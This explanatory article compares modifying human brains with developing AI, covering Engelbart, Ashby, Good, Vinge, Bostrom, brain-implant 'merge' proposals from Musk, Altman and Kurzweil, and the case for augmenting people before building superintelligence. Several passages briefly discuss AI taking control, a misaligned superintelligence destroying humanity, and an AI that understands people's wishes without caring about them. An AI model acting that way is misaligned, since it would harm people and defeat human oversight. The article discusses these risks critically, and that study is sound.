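# Augmenting human intelligence by modifying the brain, compared with developing AI

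## What augmenting human intelligence means

Human intelligence augmentation, or augmentation for short, means raising a healthy person's mental abilities, such as memory, attention, reasoning and learning speed, above what they would otherwise be. Scientists and engineers have tried or proposed many ways to do this, including stimulant drugs, brain electrodes and embryo selection. People have linked augmentation with artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s because both could provide more problem-solving power than people have now. Much of today's debate is about which should come first.

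Augmenting human intelligence could mean anything from a pill that helps a tired student think more clearly for an afternoon to a genetic programme that would produce people more intelligent than anyone in history. Strong augmentation means gains large enough to produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and weak augmentation means any smaller gain.

### Tools outside the head, and changes to the brain

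In a loose sense, anyone who writes down a telephone number has augmented their memory. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, built a research programme on this idea. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) sorts the means by which people already extend their abilities into physical artifacts, language, methods of working, and the training needed to use the other three. To show how much a simple artifact matters, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and their arms tired. He argued that if people had never had a better writing tool, record-keeping would have developed differently, and so would commerce and government. The demonstration illustrates how much people depend on tools, but it doesn't test his claim about society.

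Computers and AI assistants belong on this list of artifacts. *Intelligence Amplification*, a short reference entry from the engineering society IEEE, describes amplification as a case where the human still does the thinking and the machine extends what that person can perceive, reason about and act upon.

Modifying the brain differs from giving someone a tool. A person who loses a notebook or chatbot is roughly back where they started, whereas an altered brain goes wherever the person does. Training also changes the brain physically, as all learning does, but it works through the ordinary senses and within the learner's existing capacity. Brain modification acts directly on the chemistry, wiring or genes that set that capacity. This distinction matters when comparing augmentation with AI, because AI assistants improve only as AI does. Only brain modification might increase human intelligence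 without AI, or ahead of it.

### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment brings an impaired ability back towards the usual level, while enhancement raises a healthy ability above it. Augmentation is enhancement of the mind. The same device can be much more useful for treatment than for enhancement, or the reverse. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) noted that a brain link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick their words from menus. A healthy person who can already speak and type has much less to gain from it. Most of the human evidence on implants comes from patients, so a striking medical result may be weak evidence about augmentation.

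It isn't always clear what counts as augmentation. Iodine deficiency in early life lowers intelligence, and iodised salt prevents the loss. Most people would call that public health, though it does make children more intelligent than they would otherwise have been.

### What IQ measures

An IQ test is a set of short tasks, typically a mix of vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern completion and memory. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and the combined score estimates whatever the tasks have in common. The score leaves out important traits such as judgement, persistence and knowledge of a field, but it still predicts some real-life outcomes, even among top scorers. According to *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one study found that differences in cognitive performance among students in the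 top 1% of quantitative ability predicted differences in their later careers.

An IQ score shows where a person ranks in a population. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a trait varies in a population, equals 15 points. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130 (two SDs up), one in 740 above 145, and one in 30,000 above 160.

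Because the IQ scale records rank, it has no true zero, and someone at 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone at 70. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) printed a chart of adult scores that showed few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He took the blank space on the right of the chart as proof that human intellect has limits, as human muscle does. But some of that space is blank because of how the scale is defined. A score of 200 is 6.7 SDs above the average, where a bell curve predicts about one person in 75 billion, and the world's population is far smaller than that. A forecast of people with an IQ of 250 is shorthand for a very large shift in the causes of intelligence, and no one has ever calibrated a test that far out.

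Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, which may now be ending. Participants in *SRG 4* suggested better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families as causes, but did not agree on how much each contributed.

### People and other animals

Differences of 30 or 40 IQ points matter a great deal to the people concerned, but the whole human range looks narrow compared with the gap between people and other animals. A person with an IQ of 80 speaks a language fluently, plans for next year and can follow a fictional story. No chimpanzee does all of this, though its brain has the same broad plan at about a third of the size. No common test measures both species on the same scale, so this comparison is a judgement about what each can do, but few people would dispute it.

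Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight, but he thought something different might happen if the dog's mind were rewired first. If he is right, changing how brains are built would augment intelligence more than making them faster. Human evolution offers some encouragement, since a few million years of changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous increase in ability. Whether evolution left further gains to be made is a separate dispute.

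### The routes that modify the brain

Five routes come up again and again.

- Drugs and stimulation work on the brain a person already has. Stimulants such as modafinil alter its chemical signalling, and stimulation devices pass weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull. Bostrom thought drugs an unpromising source of large gains, though *SRG 4* suggested checking that more thoroughly.
- Implants are the most direct kind of brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, and software turns the activity they pick up into text or movement. Vinge imagined going further and putting the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, which in animals might produce "additional sense paths".
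- Genetic selection and editing mostly act before birth. In selection, a clinic compares embryos by polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects used to predict a trait such as IQ, and the parents choose among them. Editing rewrites the DNA, and an edit made in sperm, egg or embryo is a germline change, present in every cell of the child and heritable.
- Grafted neurons are living cells, often grown from stem cells, that surgeons place in the brain in the hope that they will wire themselves in. Researchers developed the technique to replace cells lost to diseases such as Parkinson's. Augmentation would mean adding cells to a brain that has lost none.
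- Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Strictly speaking it copies a brain and leaves the original alone, but engineers could then speed up the copy or edit it. It sits about halfway between augmentation and AI.

The routes also differ in how soon they take effect. A drug or an implant acts on an adult within hours or months, while a person born from an embryo chosen today will not be doing research for at least twenty years.

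### From Ashby's amplifier to Bostrom's paths

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" comes from Ashby, who had no interest in improving brains. He wrote that the Romans may sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the great gain in physical power came when James Watt turned to natural sources of power. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at hand, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one horsepower. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give the user "an I.Q. of a million". That figure makes no sense because the IQ scale has no ratios, but the engineering idea was serious.

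Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of candidates. A random source will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is the selection. But a small selection can set off a larger one. In his example, a man who wants a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can specify only what counts as a solution and build a machine that rejects everything else. The machine can then do more selection than the designer did. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which tried random internal settings until its four needles came to rest at their central positions. Most people today would classify the proposal as AI.

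Engelbart borrowed Ashby's term six years later, after some hesitation, and said it did not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence. The amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. His leading example was an architect at a screen a yard wide, who shapes a building while the computer redraws it and checks whether sun glare from the windows will blind drivers on the road above. Engelbart thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited anyone's intellectual effectiveness, and he expected dozens of disciplines to keep producing better tools and methods. If he was right, there is little need to modify the brain. He also advised researchers to take the quickest gains first and use them to reach the next ones.

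The statistician I. J. Good described a far more dramatic version of that loop, in which each improvement helps to produce another. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) considered a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, the better one could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge quotes this proviso in full. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version of the idea back to 1959 and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to outstrip people and take control.

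A participant in *SRG 4* rewrote the passage with "person" in place of "machine", so that an ultraintelligent person improves people and sets off an explosion of human ability. Others thought this version held up about as well as the original, but they had some reservations. One human lifetime is too short to master every field, however able the person. Surpassing one's own kind also doesn't guarantee the ability to make something better. For example, a wasp might surpass all other wasps in every intellectual endeavour and still be unable to build a simple computer.

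In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge listed four ways in which minds greater than human might arise: from computers, from networks together with their users, through interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and through biological improvement of the human intellect. He grouped everything except pure AI under "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely the easier route, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". That forecast has held up poorly for brain links, since AI has advanced much faster than they have. It has held up somewhat better for the Internet and for teams of people and computers playing chess, which he also counted as amplification. He had hoped to find amplification clearly safer than AI as well, but admitted that he could not. It might create a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch could turn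 out more benign than one with millions of years of deadly competition behind it.

In 2014 Bostrom compared AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, BCIs, and networks or organisations of people as paths to superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. As *SRG 4* summarises the chapter, he expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough steady progress, and thought the path to AI was less clear and might be abrupt. He judged BCIs unlikely to produce superintelligence because surgery carries health risks, eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. He thought most of the paths eventually lead to machine superintelligence.

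It might still be worth enhancing human intelligence before building superintelligent machines. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* presents human enhancement as perhaps the most attractive route, while granting that enhanced people would never keep up with machines and would bring them sooner because they would be better at computer science. The hope is that abler people would manage the change more competently.

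People who compare augmentation with AI now tend towards one of four views, and some hold more than one of them:

- People can keep pace with AI by joining with it, most likely through a brain-computer interface.
- Smarter people should come before smarter machines, because today's people may not be able enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.
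- Advanced AI will come first, and could then redesign human brains more thoroughly than human engineers ever could.
- Doctors and engineers should leave healthy brains alone, and society should not push people into altering themselves in order to compete.

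## The view that people can keep pace by joining with AI

People who hold this view expect AI to become far more capable than any unaided person, and most doubt that anyone can prevent this. They want to connect people to AI so that each advance in AI also makes the connected people more capable. People in Silicon Valley call this "the Merge". *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story by the journalist Ashlee Vance, explains the term as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. If merging worked, nobody would have to choose between powerful AI and human control of the future.

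### Musk and the slow link

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. His argument for merging has four steps:

1. People are already partly machine, because they depend on phones and computers for memory, navigation and contact with others. Musk treats these devices as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (emotions and drives) and the cortex (planning and reasoning).
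2. The link between the cortex and this third layer is slow, above all on the way out. A person can take in a picture at a glance but has to answer with a voice or two thumbs.
3. An implant could carry far more information, and with a fast enough link the person and the AI would work as one system.
4. Human wishes would go on steering that system, because the person would be part of it.

Musk has put numbers on the second step. *Human–AI symbiosis*, an entry in muskwiki, a wiki about his ideas, quotes him as saying in 2024 that a person averages "less than one bit per second over the course of a day". That is at most 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, the size of a text file of just under 2,000 words. *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), an item from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports that he told the Chinese broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that human bandwidth peaks at about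 100 bits a second, while computers exchange a trillion. He added that for an AI communicating at that speed, talking with a person would be like a person talking to a tree. His two figures for people are compatible because the first is a daily average, the second is a peak, and nobody talks or types all day.

The fourth step matters most for safety, and the picture of layers gives it some support. The cortex is much more capable than the limbic system, yet people use much of that capability to get food, comfort and company, so a more capable layer can serve a less capable one. But natural selection shaped those two layers together, in a body that survives or dies as a whole, and nothing comparable ties an AI model to the person with the implant.

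Musk claims less than his four steps suggest. muskwiki paraphrases him as saying that a faster link may help with AI safety but is no panacea. In the CCTV interview, he said that communication would be too slow even with an AI that is already friendly and willing to serve. A faster link could help such an AI find out what people want, but would do little about an unwilling one. Fortune reported that he also wants computers to send information back into the brain. That would let the AI influence the person directly as well, so joining the two into one system doesn't settle which part is in control.

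### Altman and the risk of conflict

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with an argument that didn't depend on bandwidth. In *The Merge*, an essay on his blog, he wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all happen unless people destroyed themselves first. He expected conflict between any two species that both wanted to be dominant. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, he wrote, people might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

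Altman thought that the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think. These are strange examples for an optimist, because in each the algorithm influences the person far more than the person influences the algorithm. Altman admitted that he had become "extremely addicted" to the internet himself. He also used the word "merge" very loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, which is still a tool outside the head even if someone grows fond of it.

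A merge might also replace one conflict with another, since people who joined could become rivals of those who did not. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, predicts that rich technologists would keep the chance to merge for themselves. Torres also contrasts the 2017 essay with a post of May 2026 in which Altman said OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. An implant that left its user in charge would fit both statements. It is harder to argue that uploading a mind to the cloud, which Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 he would love, would elevate the original person.

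Altman's company, OpenAI, invested in this idea in January 2026. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a research company that Altman had co-founded "in a personal capacity". Merge Labs plans to develop brain interfaces with much higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI. OpenAI expects AI software to work out what users intend even when the signals from the brain are limited and noisy. That would make the devices easier to use, but the AI would be guessing more of the user's meaning than it does when the user types a sentence.

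### Kurzweil's extra cortex

The inventor and Google researcher Ray Kurzweil wants to add thinking capacity as well as a faster link. In a 2014 TED talk he predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and planning, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. He said our ancestors' neocortex had expanded about two million years ago and credited that expansion with making language, art and science possible. Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2016) gives 2045 as his date for the Singularity, when computers will outthink the brain and allow people to live forever.

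Kurzweil's proposal would be strong augmentation if it worked. The comparison with evolution gives reason for optimism about what more cortex might do, but not about how to attach it. When the neocortex expanded during evolution, the new tissue developed along with the rest of the brain and learned with it from infancy. Kurzweil's proposal would instead connect an adult brain to hardware of a different kind.

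In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Instead of having surgery, users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. But the cap on show was a non-working mock-up, the company was still experimenting on mice, and Oreskovic judged the technology to be years away, if it ever leaves the lab.

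Kurzweil sees merging with AI as a continuation of what people have always done. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that after too many changes, a person may become someone else.

### Phoenix on why people would agree to it

Brain implants can't help humanity keep pace with AI if hardly anyone wants one. According to an abridged press article on SoylentNews, AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the audience at the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver that someone they work with would get a chip first. He predicted that audience members would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with".

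Phoenix describes a believable way for implants to spread without anyone planning it. But people who take an implant to keep their jobs have little power to bargain over its terms, which weakens the hope that merging will keep people in control. The smartphone comparison also leaves out the surgery. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, argues that few healthy people would accept a brain operation for a faster way to use a computer, according to Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026). He expects interfaces that need no surgery to become part of daily life by 2030, starting with devices that turn a deliberate intention into an action.

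### Control or integration

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), an online manifesto, makes the most explicit recent case for merging with AI as a safety measure. AI is becoming more capable, but people still direct it with keyboards, screens and clicks, a mismatch Pugnet calls the bandwidth problem. One response, "alignment-by-control", constrains the machine from outside, and another, "alignment-by-integration", couples it directly to human values and intentions. He thinks control can hold for a few years but only integration will last. He argues that people can set the terms of integration only until AI becomes too powerful to steer, an interval he calls the Phase Lock Window.

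Pugnet proposes three uses for brain-computer interfaces. The first is to widen the link between brains and computers, as Musk wants. The second is to help engineers learn how the brain works, so that they could use it as a blueprint for an aligned AI. The third is to record brain activity as training data, from which an AI would learn what people value directly instead of inferring it from what they write and make.

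The training-data proposal is the most original part, and it has a practical advantage over Musk's plan because recordings from some people might improve an AI that everyone uses. But brain activity reflects cravings and passing impulses as well as considered values, and someone would still have to decide which of them the AI should serve. An AI could also understand what people want without caring about it, as a swindler can with a victim.

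### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, an essay from about 2012, the philosopher David Pearce applies I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to people who edit their own genes, so that the growing intelligence would stay inside living brains. He considers germline changes too slow, because their gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to build up over generations, so he relies on changes to the body cells of living adults. An adult who became a little more intelligent would be better at designing the next edit, and so on in a "positive feedback loop".

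Narrow AI programs, built for particular tasks, would have a supporting role in this loop, simulating edits before anyone tried them. Pearce expects only a small minority to master the genetic code, while everyone else would use simple editing tools. He also imagines people growing new neurons from stem cells and reshaping the skull to make room for them.

Pearce gives an example of how one genetic edit can lead to another. Researchers gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the edit might add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain, and would then have two changes and their interaction to worry about. Pearce concedes that the things to consider "soon snowball", and trusts software to keep track of them.

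Speed is a serious problem for the loop. Pearce notes that engineers can copy, edit and test software quickly and cheaply, and Good's explosion depends on something similar. Pearce also accepts that proper trials of gene edits in people would take decades. Simulations could replace the trials only if they predicted what an edit would do to a whole brain, including unexpected effects such as the mice's sensitivity to pain. AI would also have to remain a narrow tool while people improved themselves.

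Pearce is less worried about a race with AI than Musk or Pugnet are. He believes digital computers have no conscious experience, and he expects people to absorb AI rather than lose to it. He thinks people with unmodified human nature and modern weapons are a bigger threat than a rogue machine.

### What the view assumes

Most versions of the merger argument, though not Pearce's, assume that limited bandwidth holds people back. In the newsletter essay *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya replies that bonobos have eyes, ears and hands about as good as ours, so their bandwidth is effectively the same. The essay attributes the difference between the species to how the brain is built, and says that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". This is a strong objection to the idea that a faster link would make people more intelligent, but a weaker one to Musk's narrower claim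 that a slow link makes AI hard to direct.

That narrower claim is also weak, because a competent and willing helper, like the secretary in Ashby's plumber example, needs few instructions. Checking the helper's work takes much longer, but the limit there is usually how fast a person can understand it, and sending messages out faster doesn't change that. No likely device would close the gap Musk describes, either. If an implant raised human output from 100 to 100,000 bits a second, computers would still be ten million times faster.

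The brain must also be able to use the extra bandwidth. Faster output helps only people who form thoughts faster than they can express them, and mdserruya argues that the timing of neurons limits the whole system to one or two hundred cycles a second. Bostrom likewise suspected bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain. Nobody has tested whether the brain can use the extra bandwidth at the speeds Musk has in mind. *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a user-submitted report on 凤凰网 about the CCTV interview, says Musk concedes that today's devices fall far short of those speeds.

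The human part of the merged system must also contribute something. If the AI does nearly all the thinking, a system that waits for its human member will lose to one that doesn't. Defenders can answer that people would contribute the goals, which for some of them is the main purpose of merging. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, expresses the hope that a "fusion of man and machine" will help people keep their collective grasp on the world. But people who contribute only goals depend on the AI to pursue them faithfully, so merging would still require a solution to the alignment problem.

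Finally, the technology has to arrive in time. In 2017 Altman reported that most guesses for the date of a merge fell between 2025 and 2075, a range that includes both success and complete failure. Pugnet's window may close within years. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until implants can augment a developing brain, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Even if surgeons could do that now, the first such children would not be adults until the mid-2040s.

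### Who has money in it

Many of the people forecasting a merge have a stake in the companies that would build it. Musk founded Neuralink, and Kurzweil advises Subsense, which has raised $27 million. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million according to Bloomberg or $250 million according to TechCrunch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives both figures and lists Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the reported investors. According to a TechCrunch source cited in AiNews' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, the largest investment came from OpenAI, which Altman runs, at a valuation of $850 million.

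Venture capital funds put $2.3 billion into neurotechnology in 2025, up from $293 million a decade earlier, according to PitchBook figures in Mint. Much of this money pays for medical devices. A financial interest is a good reason to discount confident dates, since investors pay for products they expect soon, but it doesn't make an argument wrong. Critics can have interests too. The critic mdserruya, for example, promotes a rival approach, in which a second set of brain circuits would develop alongside the first. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the brain-chip company Inbrain, thinks such devices could one day augment intelligence, but told Mint's columnist that her company would concentrate on disease first.

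## The view that smarter people should come before smarter machines

People who hold this view think the makers of an AI must get its goals right before it becomes powerful, and that nobody alive is able enough to do this reliably. Their plan is to halt the development of advanced AI, produce people much more intelligent than today's researchers, and have them solve alignment. They don't believe a faster link to an AI would keep anyone in control if the AI had the wrong goals.

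Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, has worked out the plan in more detail. His support isn't independent of theirs. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), an essay on whether human intelligence amplification would make AI more or less likely to destroy humanity, his first reason begins "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so".

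### Researchers who can't tell when they are wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has a solution, but they worry that researchers will think they have found it when they haven't. They give the example of alchemists, who fooled themselves for centuries into believing they could turn lead into gold. In principle, the alchemists should have noticed their mistake, because their state of knowledge was very different from that of someone who can do it using nuclear physics.

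Scientists usually survive such mistakes because experiments correct them. But if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Benson-Tilsen calls this a one-shot problem. He argues that people who only want to make AI more powerful can fail many times, while people who want it to be safe may get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. He concludes that a greater capacity for difficult ideas would help the people working on safety more than it would help the reckless.

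The case for augmenting people first depends heavily on how much AI researchers must get right on the first try. If engineers can find and fix the important failures in weaker AI systems, researchers need less foresight and that case weakens.

Researchers could also ask AI to solve alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to succeed where the best people have failed would already be dangerous. They add that engineers have no set of correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposal is safe. The point about checking matters most, because in many fields it's far easier to check an answer than to find one, and they think alignment is an exception.

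They expect smarter people to do better because a few scientists already have. Albert Einstein arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about sparse evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Such people would still make mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

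The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein devoted most of his last thirty years to a unified theory of physics that never worked. Great ability helped both men find deep truths, but they didn't reliably recognize when they were wrong.

### The target of seven standard deviations

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people with cognitive ability 7 standard deviations (SD) above average, or an IQ of 205. He thinks that making AI safe will require answers to philosophical problems that the present population couldn't solve in the few decades available. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is 6 SD above average, so roughly eight such people should be alive now. Only about one in a trillion reaches 7 SD, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

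He aims no higher because changing the process that creates human beings carries many risks, and going further would add unnecessary ones. The figure is a judgement, and no calculation shows that 7 SD would be enough or that 5 SD would be too little. He acknowledges that his estimates are rough, labelling the summary table in the same overview a "table of made-up numbers".

Benson-Tilsen prefers strong augmentation to weak partly because he thinks each extra point is worth more at the top of the range, where people solve problems that nobody else can. A second reason is that, on a bell curve, a large boost for a few people produces far more exceptional people than a small boost for many. The table below assumes a world of 8 billion people, a bell curve that remains accurate at the highest levels, and users drawn at random from the population.

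| Who gains | Expected number above IQ 160 | Expected number above IQ 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250,000 | 0.01 |
| 10% of people gain half an SD | 410,000 | 0.04 |
| 1% of people gain 3 SD | 13 million | 2,500 |

The weak programme reaches ten times as many people, yet would probably not produce even one person at the target.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that weak augmentation is enough easier than strong augmentation to be the better choice. The hard part of any method is learning which changes raise general intelligence, and someone who knew that could probably push the same method further. Many weak methods improve something narrower, such as alertness, or repair a deficit. They also don't add up well, since taking a second stimulant on top of the first may do harm, and removing lead from a water supply only helps once. Small gains are hard to detect because people get better at IQ tests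 with practice. He concedes that a weak method for adults could help researchers working on stronger ones.

In the overview, he dismisses cognitive drugs, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". He expects germline changes to work, and thinks editing adults' brain cells might add at most 2 or 3 standard deviations.

### Starting from a human brain

The plan would be pointless if the new people were as hard to trust as the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans come "pre-aligned". The most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and augmented people would have nearly the same brain architecture and emotions. AI companies, in contrast, train systems whose inner workings nobody understands and whose drives may be nothing like a person's. The augmented researchers would need only enough ability to design a safe superintelligence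 from principles they understood, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point by comparing augmentation with whole brain emulation. Most forms of augmentation modify a working human brain. An emulation team would have to recreate everything that makes a brain work, and would fill the gaps in its knowledge by trying things until the simulation ran. He expects the structures beneath the cortex to be the hardest to model, because they are more varied, and he thinks much of what people care about depends on them. The emulation might therefore undergo value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that nobody chose. Even a partly successful emulation, whose size would not be limited by a skull, could amount to a breakthrough in AI.

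This is a good reason to trust small changes to a brain more than a mind built from nothing, but it is less convincing for very large changes. Yudkowsky and Soares's reassurance is about "modestly smarter humans" whose intelligence rises slowly, and 7 SD is not a modest gain. Upbringing might also work less well. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), which collects reasons augmentation might do harm, Benson-Tilsen notes that society could find it harder to pass on its values to people far outside the usual range, or to notice when they were lying or mistaken.

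### What very able children go on to achieve

The best evidence on whether extra ability still matters among the most able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed very able children for decades. Its psychologists gave the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17- and 18-year-olds, to children aged 13 or younger. Most of these children would have got nearly full marks on an ordinary school test, but the SAT spread out their scores.

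In *Intellectual Precocity*, a review of the results, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all from the top 1% in ability, into four groups by SAT score. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were considerably more likely than those in the lowest to hold a doctorate or a patent, to have published research, or to earn an income in the top 5%. Similar differences remained after researchers controlled for education level and university quality. Lubinski and Benbow found no threshold above which more ability stops helping. They point out that the top 1% spans more than a third of the range of ability, so it's a mistake to treat everyone in it as alike.

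*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people from the same project who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By their thirties, 44% held doctorates, compared with about 23% of people who scored in the top 1% and 2% of the general population. About 15% held patents, compared with roughly 1% of Americans. The group included a transplant surgeon and someone who had worked on 500 musical productions.

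*When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reported similar results for 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents, so the first group's success was not peculiar to one programme.

These results make it hard to argue that intelligence beyond some ordinary level is useless. They are weaker evidence about what augmentation would do. The researchers compared people who already differed in ability and didn't raise anyone's, so family background or motivation may explain part of the pattern. Some of the achievements are also competitive. Making everyone more able wouldn't create more tenured professorships, although it could produce more inventions.

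Ability also explained only part of what people achieved. More than half of the 320 had no doctorate, and most had no patent. Lubinski and Benbow stress that interests, motivation and a person's mix of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability matter too. In a group of 563 participants, mathematical and verbal scores at age 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work people had produced by age 48. Adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. A programme that aimed only at a high IQ would therefore have limited influence over what its people were good at, and less over what they chose to do.

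None of these studies measured the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, which is to avoid being confident and wrong. Someone can get a patent for a useful idea without having that ability.

### Why 7 SD lies beyond any data

Most of the children in these two rare groups had estimated IQs of 160 or slightly more, about 4 SD above average. Someone at 7 SD would be as far above them as they are above a person with an IQ of 115. Even at 4 SD, the measurements become less precise. Kell and colleagues report that the 21 participants who later earned advanced degrees in astronomy or physics had averaged 740 out of 800 on the mathematics test before they were 13, so the test could do little to distinguish between them.

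A harder test wouldn't solve the problem, because on a bell curve the highest-ranked person alive would be only about 6.3 SD above the average, so no group exists on which anyone could calibrate a score of 7 SD. Samples at the top are also small. For *Composing Meaningful Lives* (2023), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues surveyed 334 people from the top 1 in 10,000 at age 50.

So nobody knows what a person at the target would be like. Achievement might keep rising as it does between the top 1% and the top 1 in 10,000. It might also level off, or problems that are rare at 4 SD might become common. Benson-Tilsen's objections to his own plan include that nobody understands the extremes of cognitive performance and that most large changes to a working system do harm.

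### Whether abler people would speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen takes seriously the possibility that many augmented people might go to work on AI, although he doesn't accept every objection he lists. He assumes that anyone who wants augmentation can have it, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be unworkable and unfair. Open access makes his plan harder to defend, since some of those people will want to build more powerful AI.

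Extra intelligence most speeds up work that is held back by a lack of difficult ideas. Exploratory AI research is work of this kind, and governments can hardly detect it because it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Large training runs depend less on new ideas, but they offer money and status, which attract able people. Regulation depends largely on explanation, persuasion and negotiation, mostly by people who are already alive and wouldn't benefit much from augmentation. Augmentation might therefore help AI research outpace efforts to restrain it. AI companies might also hurry to finish before augmented people could stop them.

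Alignment research could gain less than other AI research from the same increase in intelligence. Engineers who want a more capable AI can run experiments, combine their successes and divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers can't yet examine the systems that worry them most, and much of their progress consists of learning why promising approaches would fail. Each newcomer has to master those lessons before contributing. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment gains most from extremely able people, whereas AI development also gains from moderately able ones. This supports his preference for strong augmentation but complicates the plan, because early versions of any method would probably produce moderately able people.

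His main reply, in part 1, is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. The test is useful against people who prefer things as they are, but it compares fixed levels of intelligence, while several of the objections concern moving between levels. Society has had time to adapt to the current mix of abilities, and a sudden shift could upset the institutions that regulate AI. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this answer in part 2.

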